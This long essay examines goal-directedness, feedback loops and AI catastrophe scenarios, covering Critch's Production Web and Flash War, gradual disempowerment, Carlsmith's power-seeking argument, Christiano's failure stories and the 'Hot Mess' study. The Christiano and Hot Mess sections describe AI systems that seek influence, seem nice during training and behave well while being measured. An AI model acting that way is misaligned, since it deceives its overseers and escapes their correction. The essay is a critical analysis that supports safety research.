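In *The Second Cybernetics* (1963), Magoroh Maruyama argued that cybernetics had paid too much attention to loops that counteract deviations and too little to positive feedback, which amplifies them. One of his examples starts with a uniform plain where a farmer happens to settle in one spot. Others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, and a food stand opens beside the shop because farmers meet there. The growing village makes it easier to sell crops, which attracts more farms, and the village eventually becomes a city. The first farmer didn't plan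 a city and could have settled anywhere on the plain, so a historian who looks for something special about the site will find nothing.

Maruyama distinguished the two kinds of loop by counting their negative links, those in which an increase in one thing causes a decrease in the next. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts a change, and one with an even number (including zero) amplifies it. For example, more people in a city produce more garbage, which breeds bacteria, which cause disease, which reduces the population. This loop counteracts growth because it has one negative link. More people may also bring modernization and better sanitation, which reduces disease, and less disease means more people. This loop has two negative links, so it amplifies growth. Which loop prevails depends on their relative strength.

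The balance between amplifying and counteracting loops can change over time. Investment increases a firm's capital, which allows more investment, until taxes on the growing profits slow the growth and stabilize the firm's size. Maruyama suspected that distinctive cultures often form in this way, first through amplification and later through counteracting loops that keep them different from neighbors with the same geography. He gave no measurements, which would be needed to show that the same loops produced both phases.

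His examples show that the idea of negative feedback is ambiguous. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, an object's behavior is controlled by its error relative to a "relatively specific goal". Taylor thought this was the same as saying that the effects of an object's behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, but his wording isn't quite equivalent because it leaves out the goal. Taxes oppose the growth of a firm's capital, but the tax system doesn't compare that capital with a target amount. If opposition is enough for there to be a goal, the firm's final size is a goal that nobody set, but if a goal requires a standard for measuring error, it is only the size at which the firm settled.

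Maruyama also doesn't say what happens when something blocks the city's growth. Residents might rebuild after a flood because roads and customers are still there, or they might move to another town. He describes how a pattern forms and then resists change, but not how it could continue by a new means after losing the old one.

### Why a rolling ball can count as optimization

Nagel and Wright added conditions to exclude the ball in a bowl, but AI safety researcher Alex Flint's definition of optimization includes it. His 2020 essay, *The ground of optimization*, requires only that a system keep moving from a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target states despite disturbances. The system doesn't need a mind, a designer or even a separate part that does the optimizing.

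One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of two. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it heads back toward the answer:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and a guess of 3 becomes 2.916. The formula shows that the basin is smaller than the essay says, which is every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to the negative square root, and a guess of 100 jumps to about −3,899 and then swings further away with each step, like the machine that overshoots its light.

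The definition does exclude some systems. If someone moves one ball on a busy billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one, although the essay later contradicts this by giving a satellite's orbit as an example of an attractor. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the set of target states is no smaller than the set of starting states, and a drop outside the bottle does not return to it.

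One objection is that any attractor with a large enough basin now counts as an optimizing system. Requiring recovery from disturbances adds little, because a system pushed to another point in its basin still reaches the target. Both pairs of bots at $85 would qualify, as would the runaway bots with a price ceiling of $200, since every starting price above $14.90 ended at the ceiling. Critics add that an epidemic and runaway global warming would also qualify, although they call for very different responses than a capable AI system with a goal does. *Defining optimization* lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases that a definition has to handle.

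Flint accepts much of this. He writes that his optimizing systems are very close to what mathematicians call dynamical systems with attractors. The ball with a robot differs from the ball alone in being more robust, meaning that it can absorb more kinds of disturbance and larger ones. The two systems look alike if observers vary only the ball's position, but not if they also vary the obstacles. The objection is therefore right about the bare definition, but weaker against a comparison that includes blocked routes.

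The essay's other measures are less decisive. It calls a system retargetable if a tiny change would give it a new target without making it less robust. A robot passes because changing a few memory cells can make it push the ball uphill, whereas no microscopic change to a valley will make a ball roll somewhere else. But almost everything in software is easy to retarget. In the bots' market with positive feedback, if bordeebook's bot adds $5 each round instead of $4, the resting price moves from $85 to $106.25, but the new price is no more a goal than the old one was.

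Some critics argue that an agent must also be able to learn. It should be able to steer toward its target in many kinds of environment without knowing beforehand which kind it is in. The missile would not meet this requirement, because its designers built it for one kind of chase.

The table applies four of these accounts to the same systems.

| System | Rosenblueth and colleagues (1943) | Nagel | Wright | *The ground of optimization* |
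|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, it supplies no energy | No, position fixes the force | No | Yes, weakly |
| Pendulum coming to rest | No, it supplies no energy | No, angle fixes the force | No | Yes, weakly |
| Bots at $85, positive feedback | No, nothing corrects an error | No, nothing compensates | No, nobody chose the rules to reach $85 | Yes, weakly |
| Bots at $85, negative feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes, the owner chose the rule to reach $85 | Yes |
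| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile chasing an aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat counts as goal-directed under all four accounts, although it has only one way to warm a room. The accounts therefore require less than James's test, which is whether a system finds another route when the first is blocked. Correcting an error is evidence of a goal in a weak sense, but it doesn't show that a system will get around a barrier. A regulator who finds negative feedback in a group of trading programs knows that the group will resist a disturbance, but still has to find out what it does when that fails.

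The accounts disagree most about a group that does find another route although nobody designed it to. Nagel could attribute a goal to it based on its present organization, and Flint would call it a robust optimizing system. Wright would first ask whether the group behaves as it does because of the outcome. Taylor would deny that the group had a purpose unless someone or something desired that outcome.

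## Robust processes that no agent directs

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. Such a process can keep leading a group to the same outcome, despite attempts to stop it, even if no one in the group chose that outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) argued that a RAAP could end in human extinction without itself being an agent.

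Critch's everyday example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because a walker who wanders off will try to catch up, while the others keep going. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead and choose the route at different times. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. He thinks the same may be true of AI, where shutting down one system or company could leave the danger in place.

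In the restaurant example, everyone in the group wants to eat there, so they will take another street if one is closed, and by William James's test they are pursuing a goal together. But nobody in Critch's stories about AI wants the ending, so if the processes they describe are robust, something other than a shared aim must make them so.

### The Production Web

In Critch's Production Web story, competing technology firms sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, and later its engineering. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until, together, they need nothing from anyone else. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to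 digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

People benefit from this for a long time. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Each company is roughly maximizing production in its industry, but even worried board members can't tell whether it is serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

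Critch retells the story, changing which agents do what. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, and Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which doesn't depend on who automates first.

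Retelling a story with the same ending doesn't show that the ending is likely, because the author chose it each time. But the variants clarify the claim. Swapping managers and engineers only changes the order of events, like releasing a ball from a different point on the rim of a bowl. The version with stricter governments comes closer to blocking a route to that ending, but companies that face regulation in one country can expand in another.

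A much faster version involves "decentralized autonomous organizations", programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. They eventually build factories that build more factories, and each factory builds five more a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days (6¹⁰), so this version contains a runaway loop. It also has agents that themselves get around obstacles, for instance by giving homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation.

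### What competition corrects

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. In the Production Web, the loop is competition, which favors faster production methods and eliminates slower ones, including human labor. He doesn't work out how the loop would respond to a disturbance, but a simple calculation can show what the loop might restore.

Suppose that firms with human managers produce half of an industry's output and grow by 3% a year, while automated firms produce the other half and grow by 8%. After *t* years, the human-managed share is

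1.03ᵗ ÷ (1.03ᵗ + 1.08ᵗ)

The human-managed share of the industry falls to 38% after ten years and 9% after fifty. If a large automated firm brings back its human managers, that share jumps, then starts falling again. Competition therefore restores the automated share, no matter which automated firms grow.

This is negative feedback, but unlike a thermostat's, it works in only one direction. Competition penalizes firms that are less automated than their rivals, which pushes them to catch up. A firm that is more automated gains customers and extends its lead, and the others copy it, which raises the standard for everyone. The loop has no set point, like a thermostat's target temperature, at which the industry would stop automating.

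The correction also has limits. If the growth rates differ by only one percentage point (7% against 8%), human-managed firms still have 39% of the industry after fifty years. A tax that cancels the difference in growth would also remove the competitive pressure. And if all the firms agree to bring back human managers at once, none loses ground to another. Each could gain by being the first to break the agreement, though, so somebody has to enforce it.

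This fits Critch's point about persuading the whole group of walkers. He recommends reducing competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact, as well as making individual AI systems averse to marginalizing people. One reviewer of Critch's essay doubted that competition is as strong as the stories assume, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer expected more detailed scenarios could address most of these doubts.

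### Why Critch doesn't call it an agent

Critch thinks that calling these processes agents would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to do so anyway, he informally defines an agent as a process whose boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and which tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The Production Web would qualify, but so would a rumor, which involves a small part of many people's lives and survives if one person keeps quiet.

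A better reason not to call the Production Web an agent is that an agent can accept a setback now to reach its goal later. A chess program, for example, will give up a piece to win the game. Competition instead rewards whatever is faster at the moment. If every company could produce more over ten years by closing for one of them, competition alone wouldn't bring about the closure, because the first company to close would lose its customers. Individual companies can still make long-term plans, and they might agree to close together.

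Someone who treated the industry as one agent that wants production would therefore make wrong predictions in such cases, which counts against calling it a collective agent. In other cases, assuming a goal predicts the outcome as well as knowing the feedback loop does. Critch says that someone who has identified the competitive pressure can predict that automated systems will replace people, even without knowing how. Someone who assumed that the industry had a goal of maximum production would make the same prediction.

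### The Flash War

In Flash War, another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. A system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people monitor the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate, and a false alarm leads to the same result. Critch sees the same process behind both versions, in which each country deters major threats with major threats of its own.

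The war is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter whether a person or a program gives the order. But unlike competition, it escalates without being robust. A false alarm triggers one attack, which triggers another, much as selling triggered more selling in the flash crash. If somebody canceled the first launch, nothing in the story would start the war until the next false alarm.

The standoff itself might be robust. A country that switched off its automatic retaliation could worry that it was inviting an attack and switch it back on. This correction would restore the conditions that make a false alarm so dangerous. Critch doesn't describe such a correction, and mentions only the countries' deep distrust and their lack of any way to de-escalate.

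*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how an arms race could lead countries to replace human operators with AI systems. Because the AI systems are faster and possibly cheaper, keeping the humans may look irresponsible to military leaders. Each country that replaces its operators to catch up with rivals may also remove people who could have questioned a false alarm.

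In Critch's Flash War story, the malfunction is an accident, but it is fatal because both countries threaten automatic retaliation. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the two countries' systems has an independent 1% chance per year of a false alarm that starts the war. The chance of war over fifty years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sensors that are ten times as reliable would cut it to just under 10%. If both countries gave up automatic retaliation, a false alarm would no longer start a war by itself. Critch accepts both remedies, and writes that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are not mutually exclusive labels.

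### Structural risk, between accident and agency

Critch built partly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who in *Thinking About Risks From AI* objected to dividing all AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on one agent at the end of a causal chain, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, where changing one agent's behavior would barely change the danger. They compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

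One example is a prominent but disputed explanation of the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, which forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Another example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash at first looked like a failure of its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

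The pressure on Uber's engineers makes the crash partly structural. For the crash to involve a RAAP, that pressure would also have to return after somebody relieved it, and the case doesn't show whether it would. Critch notes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe say little about the control loops that make a harmful process persist. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* nevertheless treats one of its ideas as essentially the same as Critch's. It also warns that defining structural risk as any risk with especially important structural causes gives the category vague boundaries.

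RAAPs fall somewhere between accidents and agents. Repairing the faulty part can prevent an accident from recurring, but a RAAP continues after such a repair because other agents take over the missing step. Unlike an agent, however, it takes a new route only if some participant has a reason to take one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, explains it through roles. To understand a market failure, he would check for monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any particular firm did.

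This kind of explanation may understate people's responsibility. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that the word "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Uber's engineers, for example, were under pressure, but they still chose to turn off the brake.

The category is also broad. Critch applies it to Charles Perrow's tightly coupled systems, because engineers often patch the problems of tight coupling by adding more tight coupling. He thinks some RAAPs are useful, and supports a proposal to have regulatory solutions compete in something like a market so that regulation keeps up with technology.

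### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest later version of this view. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power, even if each system did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more because the institutions need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

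A government's dependence on its people acts as corrective feedback. If it treats them badly enough, it loses revenue and cooperation, and may face a revolt. If AI systems supply the labor, the taxes and the security forces, this feedback weakens, although nobody set out to remove it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

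Competition drives this process, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries that limit AI risk falling behind. Positive feedback between institutions can then speed up the process, as companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in ways that increase their profits.

Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. If automation leaves people without wages, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money and have less political influence over it, because it would no longer need their taxes.

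People might end up prosperous but powerless, or unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest taxes and mandatory human oversight, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries would have strong reasons to evade them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

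*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

### Would people stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback and omit the resistance that would slow them down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. The people who lose work to AI will often be highly skilled and better able to organize than those workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide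 loss of control less likely.

The claim about positive feedback is overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss elections, strikes and revolts. They argue that AI will weaken these corrections, partly by helping governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička's objection is stronger as a point about timing, since resistance could begin while governments still need human police and taxpayers. The historical cases don't show that such resistance would succeed, and he concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Differences between countries could help either side, because people would have places to hold out but competition would penalize the countries that lag behind.

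*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the framework may be too generous in assuming that institutions now serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence of the kind that rentier states provide. A second reviewer of Critch's essay, agreeing with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought that the biggest dangers involve agency and that the essay distracts from them.

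*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this kind of catastrophe is a tenth as likely as one caused by misaligned AI (AI that doesn't reliably do what people want) or an extreme concentration of power. It adds that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be good. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear.

That question bears on whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. Competition explains why a single company or country has trouble turning back, but not why all of them together couldn't. To explain that, Kulveit and colleagues rely on their claim that AI will make it harder for people to coordinate.

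In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors argued that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve collective problems in people's favor. The author was uncertain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. If several local governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also race to be the first to make binding threats, and the arms race would continue.

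## What the argument for AI catastrophe needs from a goal

People usually survive crashes and arms races, and rebuild afterwards. Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe therefore think it would require AI systems that seek outcomes of their own and adapt when people try to stop them, not a runaway feedback loop alone.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, set out this view in six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. He saw them as a version of a "core argument" that runs through earlier work by writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. By 2070:

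1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make plans in pursuit of objectives, and will understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
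4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that all six premises were true, but called the estimate highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His fifth premise concerns the total effect of many systems, so it doesn't require a single dominant AI or a group with a shared goal. Thousands of systems with unrelated objectives could each take some power from people.

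### From a goal to a conflict

The argument first needs a system that seeks the same outcome under many different conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how neural networks could learn to plan toward goals with a broad scope, and how such goals could lead them to seek power after deployment. A runaway loop, like the one that drove up the book's price, does not consistently reach one outcome when conditions change. Competition between firms comes closer to meeting the requirement, because it can lead to the same automated industry by several routes.

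Next, the system needs a reason to acquire resources and stay in operation. Almost any objective gives it one. A system looking for new antibiotics can test more molecules if it has more computers, and none if somebody shuts it down. Carlsmith expects sufficiently intelligent and strategic planners to have such incentives by default. He is more cautious about the popular comparison in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees didn't steer human evolution.

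Runaway loops can also consume resources. A wildfire burns the trees it reaches without leaving any to fuel a fire next year, whereas a planner can save resources for later or give some up now to avoid a conflict it would lose.

Finally, the system has to treat human countermeasures as obstacles and plan around them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage remains "passive" however severe it is. A runaway loop can't plan around countermeasures, although it can sometimes appear to. Boorse's leaking hose disables the person who comes to repair it, but a second repairer can fix it by wearing a mask, because the hose won't counter the mask.

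### An adversary or a lack of time

Warnings about AI often combine two arguments. In the first, an adversary defeats people's attempts to respond to the danger. In the second, the harm is complete before anyone can respond, so the cause doesn't need to have a goal.

A harmful process is harder to stop if an adversary learns from each failed attempt. Suppose each countermeasure has a 50% chance of stopping the process, and people can try again when one fails. If the process never changes, the chance of stopping it within five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Now suppose an adversary learns enough from each attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. The chance of stopping it within five attempts falls to about 70%, and further attempts can't raise it above about 71%.

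The speed argument depends instead on how long people need to respond. If a faulty program copies itself to other machines and their number doubles every hour, one infected machine becomes more than a billion in thirty hours (2³⁰). A response that takes two days comes too late, even if the program would have been easy to remove in the first few hours. If the number doubled every week, people would have about seven months before it passed a billion.

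Carlsmith repeats a comparison from Bostrom that suggests how large the speed difference could be. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. But an AI system may still have to wait for a factory or a delivery, so not everything it does would be ten million times faster.

Speed isn't enough, because the harm must also last. The flash crash took minutes, but most prices recovered almost as quickly. In Critch's Flash War, automated retaliation kills everyone, so the harm is permanent even if nothing keeps the war going. Critch notes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, which might make extinction less likely. He also imagines a slow war in which both sides reluctantly build more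 and more lethal robots until nobody is left.

The two arguments call for different precautions. A mandatory pause helps against a fast loop because it gives people time, but an adversary could wait for the pause to end, or behave well until people decided they no longer needed the rule. Carlsmith relies mainly on the argument about an adversary and puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid jump in AI capabilities.

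### A whimper and a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two routes to failure, one gradual and one sudden. The gradual route starts with AI systems that are very good at reaching goals people can easily measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, for instance, so automated law enforcement might eventually suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

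For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they have to leave that work to AI systems too, and those systems learn by trial and error to satisfy some other simple measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects large-scale reforms to eventually meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers". Each of these systems has a goal, but none needs the goal of ending human control. If they blocked one reform after another by different means, they might amount to a collective agent. Christiano doesn't show that they would, and some of their goals would presumably conflict.

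The sudden route involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence can gain it by performing well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Testing whether a system seems nice may only reward it for seeming nice. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. He also sees a reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and might teach them to do roughly the right thing before they are capable of seeking influence this way.

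Influence-seeking systems cooperate as long as people could recover if those systems failed. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, and the failures spread to others. At that point, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from cooperating.

In this story, the cascade causes much of the destruction, and it could do so even among systems with no goals beyond their ordinary tasks. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. He thinks the same concern applies whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

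### Would an aligned firm harm its owners?

Critch's Production Web scenario, in which competing automated companies eventually use up what people need to live, was meant to show that catastrophe doesn't require a malicious actor. In the comments on his essay, Christiano asked where an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that such a firm would also automate its work and produce about as efficiently as its rivals, but that if food and oxygen ran short, its AI system should put as much effort into securing them as other systems put into building factories.

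Critch replied that competition would gradually weaken alignment. In his example, an automated chief executive at first checks its decisions with the company's board. These meetings slow the company, so the board asks for fewer of them, even if the executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies stop cutting back on meetings, but the boards fail to agree. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls will compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

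For Christiano, a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He therefore thinks the story still depends on AI systems that fail to do what their owners want. The dispute is partly about the word "aligned", but the two also disagree about how many resources it takes to look after people.

Christiano thought it would cost very little. Suppose that most of the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while one owner saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is smaller still:

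10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The owner keeps 69% of the original share and is thousands of times richer. Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thought that firms that ignored human values could gain a decisive advantage early on, while countries and companies were still failing to bargain.

Critch also suggested that the productive parts of rival societies might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do, because they share a simple aim. This would bring the Production Web closer to being a collective agent. Christiano asked why competition would favor such cooperation, since a US manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But firms with separate interests ordinarily make such deals,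 so this doesn't show that the monopolies share a goal.

Another participant doubted that governments would fail to act, because honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, and only a few powerful governments would need to reach an agreement. Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century of a race in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until humans die out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Neither estimate comes from a model, but they show how far he is from the view that catastrophe requires one AI system to seize control.

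### Consistent goals or a hot mess

The adversary argument assumes that when advanced AI systems go wrong, they go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether current models do. They ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

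Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the right answer is 10 and a model answers 14 every time, all of its error is bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average answer is right, all of its error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/(9 + 4), or about 0.31. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses an equivalent measure for probabilities.

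The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split a model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length, variance also made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

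The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger these models were, the lower their bias and variance, but bias fell faster, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

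Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for cases where training rewards the wrong thing, because a capable model could then pursue the wrong goal consistently. That exception covers much of Christiano's gradual route to catastrophe, in which people train systems on measures such as profit.

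In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely "incoherent", yet it rarely makes mistakes and could be extremely capable. He also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

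In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another defended the findings on size because incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those settings was a small experiment with a mathematical function, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by how intelligent and coherent they seemed, so neither is much evidence of how a powerful AI system would fail.

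The finding that answers vary more with longer reasoning is firmer as a correlation, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. In that case, the extra variation would come from the questions rather than from any tendency of models to lose track of their goals.

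Another problem is that a deceptive model might behave well while researchers measured it. The second author replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, but this is true only if it acts on its hidden goal during the test. The experiments also didn't test whether a model would find another route to its goal when its usual one was blocked, and finding other routes is what makes an adversary hard to stop.

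Even if a single model's errors are mostly random, a large group's errors may not be. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a trading model each buy one share too many on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is ten shares. Variance makes up about 99% of one copy's mean squared error. If the random errors are independent, they mostly cancel when the orders are added together, leaving a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, but the shared bias adds up to 10,000 shares. Variance is then only about 1% of the group's mean squared error. The group predictably buys too much because its members share a bias, even though it has no goal.

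When agents react to one another, random errors may not cancel out. In Qi and Guan's simulated traffic, small differences between drivers' choices grew into a jam. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, thought accidents were more likely than a single misaligned AI taking over. But according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he also found it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes.

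## Whether pricing algorithms settle at high prices or defend them

A high price can be stable for two reasons. The sellers' programs may simply have settled on it, as the imaginary bots did at their $200 ceiling, or each program may respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Customers pay the same price in both cases. Many economists use the word "collusion" only for the second, and they have tried to distinguish the two in simulated markets.

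Most of these experiments use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the total profit that will follow from each possible action in each situation, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each action it adjusts the estimate it used, for example like this:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

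Here 0.15 is the learning rate, and 0.95 is the weight that the program gives to profits one period later.

### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make, and in every period both programs chose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. In a one-period game, competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less over time. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

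Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, it averaged 85%, so each firm earned about 44% more than it would have under competition. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

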